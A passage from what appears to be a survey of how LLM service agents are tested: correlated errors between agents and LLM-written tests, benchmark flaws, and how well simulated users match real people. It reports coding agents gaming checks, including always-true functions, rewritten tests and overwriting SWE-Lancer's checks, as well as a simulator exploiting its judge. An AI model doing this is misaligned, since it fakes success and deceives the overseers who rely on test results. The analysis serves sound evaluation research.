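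*PolicyBank* (2026), which studies agents that improve their understanding of written rules, separates the rules as written (π_spec) from what the organisation actually requires (π_req). Its test tasks build on known errors in τ-bench, where a task's expected answer contradicts the written rules. The usual repair is to change the expected answer to fit the rules, but *PolicyBank* keeps the answer and treats the rules as wrong. Either repair removes the contradiction, and nothing in the benchmark shows which is right. At a real airline, someone who knew what the company wanted would have to decide.

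Even tests from outside the loop can let errors through. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced human-written changes to open-source projects with LLM-written ones and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o did best, passing the tests for 124 changes. The researchers then inspected 212 changes by hand and found code that passed its tests but was wrong.

### A rule that nobody wrote down

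Suppose some of the hotel's guests book through a travel website, which takes their money and pays the hotel after the stay. The staff know to send these guests back to the website for a refund, but nobody thought to mention this in the description. The LLM writes no requirement about it, and all the simulated guests book directly, so the agent passes every scenario. When a real guest who booked through the website cancels two hours later, the agent refunds 200 euros that the hotel never received.

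The score doesn't reveal such gaps, because it is calculated only from the scenarios that exist. AgenTest, the rule-based testing method, partly fills them by adding rules from an LLM's general knowledge. This works for practices that many businesses share, and an LLM might well guess the rule about travel websites. But it can't guess that this hotel has promised its regular guests 48 hours instead of 24.

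### A rule that agent and test misread alike

A rule on the list can also be ambiguous. Sofia booked on Monday, moved her stay to another week on Thursday, and wants to cancel on Friday morning. The rule gives guests a full refund if they cancel "within 24 hours of booking". The hotel counts from Monday, so she gets nothing. An LLM that writes the agent's prompt may assume the 24 hours restart when a guest changes the dates, and the agent will then refund her. If the same LLM also writes the test, it will probably treat the refund as correct, and the test won't catch the error.

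How much the tests catch depends on whether the two misreadings go together. Imagine 100 ambiguous points in the rules, each with one right reading and one wrong one. The agent gets 20 of them wrong, and so does whoever writes the tests. If the misreadings are independent, the test writer errs on a fifth of the agent's 20 errors, which is 4, and the tests catch the other 16. If both get the same 20 wrong, the tests catch none. In between, with a misreading rate p and a correlation φ between the two sets of errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the share of the agent's errors that the tests catch is

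(1 − p)(1 − φ)

| Misreadings | Agent wrong, test right: caught | Both wrong: passes | Agent right, test wrong: false alarm | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (φ = 0) | 16 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Partly shared (φ = 0.39) | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 | 49% |
| Identical (φ = 1) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The correlation in the middle row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLM judges. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure is only a rough guide to how correlated LLMs' errors are when they interpret business rules.

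If the loop always treats the tests as correct, it ends with 20 wrong readings in every row of the table, because each false alarm makes the agent adopt the test writer's mistake. Independent tests help only if somebody looks at the disagreements (32 in the first row) and finds out which side is right.

Ambiguities of this kind turn up in carefully made benchmarks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 17 points in the rules of τ²-Bench's airline and online shop where a competent employee could defend more than one action. For example, the airline forbids passengers on the cheapest fare from changing flights but lets them upgrade to a better cabin. The rules don't specify whether a passenger may change flights after upgrading.

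Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such a point. Cao ran each task four times with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3. GPT-5 passed 32% of its runs on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest. The gap for the other two models was about five points. The percentages for the seven tasks are rough because each model had only 28 runs on them.

One of the seven tasks depends on an airline rule that mentions compensation after the agent has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the booking. All three models tended to treat the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the compensation. The person who wrote the expected answer had read the rule more generously, and all 12 runs failed. If any of the three models had written the test, most or all of those runs would probably have passed.

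### Do independent authors make the same mistakes?

Engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s. Working out the correct output for thousands of test inputs takes a lot of work, so some proposed having two teams write the same safety-critical program separately. If both programs gave the same output for an input, the engineers would treat it as correct. A related method, N-version programming, runs several versions side by side and uses the majority output. Both methods depend on separate authors rarely making the same mistake.

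In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs. Students at two American universities each wrote one from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to be admitted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

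If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, this would happen on about 126 of the million inputs. It happened on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

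The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Several programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up. This is a problem for a loop that tests its own agent, because the hard rules are the ones that most need a test.

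Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with LLM coding agents. It combined five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the admission test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the vendor or the language often made no difference. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

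Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical shortcut, which gives the wrong circle around some sets of three points. Others came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Even so, when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. A second author can therefore be useful without being fully independent.

Two large studies from 2025 measured the overlap between LLMs' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used more than 350 models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with three wrong options per question, the rate was 60%, against 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On another, it was 42% against 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting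 than others, so any two test-takers, human or not, would agree more often than chance. But when both models were wrong, pairs from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what this overlap does to judges. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they used a measure that subtracts this:

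κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

Researchers had nine LLM judges mark the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model on 67%. On multiple-choice questions marked with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

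Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, so switching to newer models won't necessarily fix the problem and may make it worse. Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues note that they did not establish the cause of the correlation. Neither study measured how often an LLM agent and an LLM test writer misread the same business rule.

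The closest evidence on writing tests comes from programming. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five LLMs had written and asked the same models for tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation where it saw only the task description.

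Asking the model to reason step by step, check its own tests, or write more tests didn't close the gap. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives a likely reason. Models that saw faulty code wrote more tests that confirmed the fault (3.84% of all tests) than tests that exposed it (2.98%).

A developer can apply this result with almost no extra work by never showing the agent's prompt or transcripts to the model that writes the expected results. But even the tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues had picked faults that were hard to find, so such tests would miss a smaller share of ordinary faults.

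### A check that rewards the wrong behaviour

An LLM can read a rule correctly and still write a bad acceptance check for it. For example, Jonas wants to cancel even without a refund, but the LLM might copy the expected result from Marta's scenario, where the booking stays active. Version 2 of the hotel's agent, which wrongly refused to cancel for Jonas, would then pass. Version 3, which correctly cancels his booking, would fail, and the loop would keep revising the agent until it refused him again.

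In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used tests of LLM agents. They checked whether each test's tasks could be solved only by an agent with the ability the test claims to measure, and whether a positive result meant that the agent had done the task. Seven of the ten tests had flaws on the first criterion, and seven had flaws on the second.

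Their best-known finding is that an agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by doing nothing. These tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. These tasks made up 38% of the airline set, so an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, scored 35%. In the retail set, only 6% of tasks had this flaw.

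The hotel's four scenarios have this problem too. An agent that never does anything passes Marta's and Petra's, where no booking should change. It scores 50%, the same as versions 1 and 2. With the wrong check for Jonas, it would score 75%. Running a do-nothing agent before the real one takes a few minutes and shows how much an agent can score without acting.

The audit found other faulty checks too:

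- In a few τ-bench tasks, the check looked for certain words anywhere in the agent's messages, so an agent that recited the entire database would pass.
- SWE-Lancer, a test of programming work, kept its checks in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace them with a statement that is always true and score 100% without solving anything.
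- In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, websites had changed since the benchmark's developers wrote the checks. The outdated checks failed good work, which made one set of results 28 percentage points too low.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is more favourable to τ-bench and uses it partly because comparing databases gives "unambiguous success criteria". The criteria are unambiguous in that everyone who runs the check on the same database gets the same verdict. That verdict can still be wrong every time, as with the do-nothing agent, and people who read the same conversations don't always agree with τ-bench's score.

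### Bringing in information from outside

Developers have several ways to make a loop less circular, and each helps with different failures.

They can take the requirements from existing procedures and transcripts of real conversations instead of a short description. Sierra's Ghostwriter accepts both, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan has compiled tests from its operating procedures. This is the main remedy for unwritten rules. A few dozen of the hotel's old chats would probably include one in which the staff sent a guest back to the travel website. Transcripts also record the staff's mistakes, so someone has to decide which habits are rules. Cao points out that companies write procedures for employees who know the business and can ask a supervisor, so the procedures can leave gaps that an agent will fill by guessing.

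Having a second model write the tests helps, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the programs in groups of three by voting on their answers. Voting achieved 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when all three programs came from the same model. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages or prompts.

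Kohli's panel of judges gives a similar picture. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if they were independent. The panel did no better than its best member. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are differences of opinion. People often disagree in the same way about the business rules that cause trouble in a loop.

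A person who knows the hotel brings in knowledge that no model has. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that LLM-written tests for LLM-written code found at most about 30% of the faults, even with a written specification and inputs known to trigger the fault. It concludes that people still have to check the expected answers. Checking all of them is a lot of work. It would take less work to have two models write the expected results separately and show the hotel's manager only the cases where they differ. The manager would then see Sofia's case if just one of the models had misread it, but not if both had.

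When checks run in code, such as database queries, the verdict no longer depends on a judge's opinion of the conversation. Verdicts become repeatable, and a persuasive agent is less able to influence them. But if the model misread a rule when it wrote the test, the code will enforce that misreading. If the expected result wrongly gives Sofia a refund, the query will fail an agent that correctly refuses her one.

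Code helps more when it enforces rules inside the agent's tools. Cao found two ambiguities in the online shop's rules, but neither affected any task, because the shop's tools rejected the disputed actions however the agent read the rules. The airline's tools left more decisions to the agent. A developer who builds a rule into a tool still has to choose one reading, but only once, and people can see the choice.

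The alternative is to repair tests one at a time. τ³-Bench, the revised version of the benchmark, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified, but it did not change the airline's rules. One task now allows a passenger to upgrade and then change the flight, while another requires the agent to refuse this. Adding one sentence to the rules would have settled both cases.

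Developers can also hide the tests from whoever builds the agent. This prevents the kind of tampering that SWE-Lancer allowed and makes it harder to write an agent that handles only the tested cases. It doesn't help against a shared misreading, because a model can make the same mistake as the test's author without seeing the test.

### StrongDM's software factory

The strongest case for letting models build and test software without human review comes from StrongDM, a security software company. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its co-founder McCarthy (2026) describes a three-person team that started in July 2025 with the rules that people must not write or review code. The team's software manages who can access services such as Slack and Google Docs, so mistakes could be serious.

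The team had problems with its tests almost immediately. Its coding agents passed narrow tests by writing functions that always returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test stored with the code to match its program. The team responded by describing complete user stories, which they too call scenarios, and often storing them outside the code. They compare these to the data that machine-learning researchers hold back from training.

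An LLM helps judge the results, and the team reports a measure called satisfaction, which is the fraction of all runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working copies of Slack, Okta, Jira and three Google services.

These copies could have had the same problem, with a model misreading how Slack works and then testing its software against its own misreading. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, reports that the team guarded against this by giving the agents the services' public documentation and requiring the copies to work with popular programs that other developers already use to connect to the real services. Those programs come from outside the loop, so a copy that behaves differently from the real Slack has a good chance of failing.

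According to StrongDM, people also take part at the start by defining what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. But Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no human reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copy, which makes it hard to trace who is responsible for a failure. Both descriptions could be accurate if people outline the scenarios and agents turn them into tests. McCarthy's account shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models draft at least some of them. How much people change or add is important because their contribution is the loop's main source of validation.

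The account does show that a very small team can build substantial software this way. Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the work began, and saw working demonstrations of the copied services and of simulated users testing the software. The team has since released a system for storing agents' conversation histories, which has about 32,000 lines of code. The cost may be high, since McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement.

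McCarthy gives no figures for how reliable the software is. He reports no count of faults that customers found after the scenarios had passed, no comparison with similar software that people had reviewed, and no test of whether a high satisfaction score corresponds to satisfied users. Willison was impressed by the visit but still considers it an open question how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests.

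## How closely do simulated users behave and judge like real people?

Even with correct requirements and a correct acceptance check, an agent's score depends on who plays the customer. An agent that copes with a patient, well-organised Marta Klein may fail with a guest who types three words at a time and can't find her booking number. Researchers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between an agent's performance with simulated users and with real ones. The term comes from robotics, where robots trained in simulation often struggle in the physical world.

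Zhou and colleagues measured the gap by running all 165 tasks of τ-bench with people in place of the simulated customer. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a customer's instruction, played that customer in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task, for a total of 495 conversations, so the researchers could also see how much people differ from one another. They then had 31 LLM simulators play the same customers with the same agent.

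### Six measures of likeness

The study scores each simulator from 0 to 100 on six measures and averages the scores into a User-Sim Index. It also compares the three groups of people with one another to see how high a simulator could reasonably score. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator.

| Measure | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Highest of any simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
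| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Information | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions, objections | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Outcome | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
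| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Each of the four behavioural measures averages several simple counts. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, their agreement is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3% of theirs, which gives an agreement of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives an agreement of about 7.

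For the outcome measure, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers at each level. The average difference is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

where n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and each p is a success rate. ECE stands for expected calibration error. An ECE of 0.10 means that the simulator's success rates are off by ten percentage points on average, and the outcome score is then 90. For the ratings measure, an LLM answers the survey about the same conversations that people rated, and the score falls as its answers move away from theirs.

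A simulator can do well on some of the six measures and poorly on others, so a developer who looks only at the index can miss important information. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, the agent's success rates were as close to those with human customers as the three human groups' rates were to one another. Claude's index was only 60.3 because it didn't write like a customer, but it would be a better choice for estimating success rates than several simulators that rank above it.

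### Polite, forthcoming and easy to serve

The simulators differed most from people in style. One participant, who was returning an air purifier, typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight, partly because the agent's first attempt to find the account failed.

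Simulators also responded differently from people when a conversation went wrong. In an airline task, a participant faced with the wrong booking wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user in the same task, apologised and suggested other ways to proceed. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures come from matching words in all user messages, including those that didn't follow a mistake by the agent, so they describe a general tendency and don't measure reactions to particular errors.

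The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe such simulators as an "easy mode", in which customers volunteer what the agent needs and cooperate when it makes a mistake. The transcripts fit this explanation, but the study didn't vary one behaviour at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes to the 14-point difference.

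A simulator that produces a lower success rate isn't necessarily more realistic. Researchers had fine-tuned, or further trained, four of the 31 simulators to imitate users or human conversation. All four produced success rates below 63.6%, but their index scores were also low. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

The human data also has limits. The participants were playing a role, so they had less reason to argue than a guest who is about to lose 360 euros. The study used an LLM judge to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant seemed to have played the part properly, which may have removed some of the confusion and carelessness that real customers bring. The faulty τ-bench tasks affected both people and simulators, so they matter more for the exact percentages than for the comparison.

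The main study also used only one agent. In a smaller check, five of the simulators talked to an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they ranked in nearly the same order, with only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini swapping places. No people talked to this second agent, so the check can't show whether the gap in success rates would be the same.

### Ratings that are too kind

LLMs that fill in the customer survey tend to give higher ratings than people do. The study examined GPT-5.1 closely because its ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. When rating whether the agent felt human-like (no, partially or yes), GPT-5.1 averaged 1.11 steps above people, or 55% of the two-step scale. Its overall score for the agent was too high by 18% of the scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

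τ-bench's own check disagreed with people as well. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. They judged a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same for passes and failures.

The participants may have been wrong when they disagreed with the check, because customers can't see the company's database and may not know its rules. The first version of the hotel's agent gave Marta a refund that the rules didn't allow, and she would have called that a success. A developer needs the database check to learn whether the agent followed the rules, and needs people to learn what the conversation was like.

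Simulators can track people's ratings fairly well in some settings. SimulatorArena, a 2025 benchmark by Dou, Galley and colleagues, uses 909 conversations in which people worked with 18 AI assistants on mathematics and writing. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) report in *AutoSim* that simulators given a profile of the user reached a rank correlation of about 0.70 with human judgments, where 1 is an identical ranking. This supports using simulators to compare assistants, though their ratings could still be too high.

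### Differences between groups of users

A single figure for "people" also hides differences among them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. They chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in the agent's five runs with a simulated customer, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

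With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is close to 50% only because larger errors partly cancel out. It succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on the tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the error on the hardest tasks may be chance, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

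The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who said they spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who said they spoke African American Vernacular English. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. The simulator also predicted the agent's success rates less accurately for the Black participants, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the White participants.

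Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the lower-scoring group had only 22 people. Each group combined a dialect with a race, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A simulator that predicts the hotel's average guest well could still fail to show that the agent serves some guests much worse than others.

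An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two versions of an agent could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

People and simulators also proceed differently outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations from people with 1,856 from simulators about planning trips, meals, gifts and learning. Simulators more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people more often worked through a problem step by step. Part of the difference may be due to the assistants used, since people talked to assistants from several companies and simulators talked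 only to GPT models.

### Why a good assistant can make a poor customer

Companies train assistants to be thorough, well organised and accommodating, and telling one in a prompt to play a customer doesn't undo that training. But a customer's job is to decide what the conversation is about, insist on it if necessary, and leave when it is done.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users stay in their role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who needed help with the question would be unlikely to supply the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, usually did. It stayed in its role in only 39% of the 2,000 trials, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did so in 80%.

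In another test, the assistant couldn't answer the simulated user's question and suggested a different topic. As the simulated user, GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time and GPT-4o mini 89%. In the hotel example, a simulated Marta who goes along with the assistant's suggestions might accept a voucher that her instruction doesn't allow.

The conclusion Naous and colleagues drew from comparisons like these, that better assistants make worse simulators, is too strong as a general rule. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more capable model can simulate a user better or worse, so a developer has to test it in that role.

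Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, and UserLM-8b learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when to end the conversation. Training worked better when it started from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

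UserLM-8b stayed in its role in 94% of the multiple-choice trials and kept to its question in 95% of the other trials. When it replaced GPT-4o as the user in conversations about mathematics and programming, the success rate of a GPT-4o assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in its instructions, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, so some of the assistant's failures may be due to changes in the task rather than more lifelike wording.

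UserLM-8b did much worse on τ-bench's longer instructions. Zhou and colleagues gave it an index of 62.0. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details in each message as people did, and it sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

### Losing track of the goal

A simulator can sound like a customer and still ask for the wrong thing. For *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) read about 50 conversations in which small models played customers, and sorted the models' departures from their instructions into five kinds.

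| Failure | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing up parts of the goal | Returns both items when it should return one and exchange the other | 33% |
| Contradicting the instructions | Invents card details that the customer doesn't have | 23% |
| Ending at the wrong time | Leaves before the agent has replied, or never stops | 21% |
| Running out of turns | Reaches the length limit before making all the bookings | 12% |
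| Fixing on one part | Keeps asking for something impossible and neglects the rest | 11% |

To allow such failures to be measured automatically, one LLM split each customer's instruction into parts, such as a task, a preference or a character trait. After every turn, another LLM updated the status of each part. A task counted as attempted if the customer had made a reasonable effort and the agent had prevented its completion, so the agent's failures weren't counted against the simulator. The LLM's verdicts matched those of human annotators 86% of the time.

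Five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts. They were much better at pursuing tasks than at staying in character. In τ-bench's shop setting, Llama 3.3 70B attempted or completed 99.6% of its tasks but followed only 46.1% of its instructions about how to behave, such as revealing little about itself. A customer who reveals everything makes the agent's job easier, but a database check can't detect that kind of failure.

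Reminding the simulator of its progress before each message raised the average success rate in most cases, by up to about five points. Mehri and colleagues then trained two small models on conversations produced this way and used reinforcement learning to reward them for staying on goal. The largest total gain was 14.1 points. Both models also improved by about nine points on τ-bench's airline tasks, which were not used in training.

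Larger simulators make such errors too. For τ²-Bench, annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The customer made at least one error in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. Errors made the task impossible to complete in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively.

The telecom customer made fewer errors because code controls much more of what it can do. It has a simulated phone, so when the agent asks whether mobile data is on, the customer can check the phone's settings instead of inventing an answer. This restores some of the reliability of the older agenda-based simulators. A developer could similarly give Marta a simulated inbox with her booking confirmation.

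Errors in the simulator can therefore raise or lower an agent's score. A cooperative simulated customer makes tasks too easy, and a confused one makes some of them impossible. If the two effects cancel out, the success rate may look right even though the agent passes some conversations it would fail with real customers and fails others it would pass.

### Realism through prompts and personas

Describing people's behaviour in the prompt is the easiest way to try to improve a simulator, but it can make the simulator less realistic. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. Some habits became more like people's. For example, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people. But messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%,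 when people's rate was 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in the agent's success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

An automatic search for better instructions has helped more. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes up to ten personas for each task. The personas talk to an agent, and a classifier uses 19 counts based on Zhou and colleagues' measures to estimate how human each conversation looks. A second score is higher when the personas together cover more of the range of behaviour found among real users. An LLM then reads some of the best and worst conversations and rewrites the program. This process runs for up to 70 rounds.

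The resulting instructions were more practical than "be impatient", such as not giving order numbers in the opening message and answering only one requested detail at a time. On τ²-Bench's shop tasks, the average of the four behavioural measures rose from 35.1 with the standard simulator to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. The search had optimised many of these counts, so a large gain is unsurprising.

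A blind test is stronger evidence. Sixteen annotators judged the persona-driven customers to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real customers (80.0%) and much more often than the standard simulator (46.5%). The test used only 87 conversations, and it shows that the simulated customers read as human, but not that an agent succeeds with them as often as it does with people.

### Changing the prompt or changing the model

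Zerhoudi and colleagues compared prompt editing with fine-tuning in conversational search, where a user asks a series of related questions and a program retrieves passages that may answer them. They took their real messages from a public test collection. The collection's organisers wrote these messages, so the messages only approximate those of ordinary users.

An LLM asked to play a searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, while real searchers wrote 12.8. A prompt could easily fix the length, but a classifier could still tell the simulated messages from real ones. No prompt brought the classifier's AUC below about 0.85, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. When a small model fine-tuned on real messages wrote the simulated ones, the AUC was 0.45.

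Three people compared 30 pairs of conversations and identified the prompted simulator in 28 to 30 of them. With the fine-tuned simulator, they were right in 4 to 11. Guessing would give about 15, so they more often took the fine-tuned simulator for the human. This suggests that a simulator can convince readers without writing quite like the people in the data.

On a difficult set of 116 questions, the real users' searches scored 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top results, compared with 0.03 for the fine-tuned simulator's searches and 0.15 for the prompted simulator's. A team that required a score of 0.05 for release would have released the system if it had relied on the prompted simulator, even though the system found nothing relevant for real users on 86% of the questions. Asking the prompted simulator to be brief reduced the overestimate but didn't remove it.

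On an easier set of questions, none of the simulators was noticeably inaccurate. The ranking of search systems was also the same whichever simulator wrote the searches. Both results fit Balog and Zhai's argument that an imperfect simulator can be good enough for comparisons.

Fine-tuning seems to have a clear advantage here, but the personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* show that prompts can achieve more than they did in Zerhoudi and colleagues' attempts. The two studies used different tests. The classifier that guided the persona search used only 19 counts as input, while the one in *AutoSim* used the messages themselves and could detect differences in wording. Nobody has tested both kinds of simulator in the same way, with the same agent and the same people.

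### Staying on task and sounding natural

Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce typical messages, and many different messages would be equally typical. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore rewarded a model for being hard to tell from a particular person. An LLM judge sees examples of what the person wrote before, along with a real reply and a simulated one. It gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulated reply seems much more likely to be the real one. The reward is

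r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 is there because early versions of the model learned to exploit the judge, producing replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. In a test with 360 people, participants chose the trained model's reply over the real one 57% of the time in chats with AI assistants and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. The test used single replies, so it didn't require the model to pursue a goal through a whole conversation.

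*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) counted a simulated conversation as valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of the required information, explicitly signaled the end of the conversation, avoided basic faults such as copying its instructions, and passed as human on at least one of three automatic detectors.

| User | Information conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid conversations |
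|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 after fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
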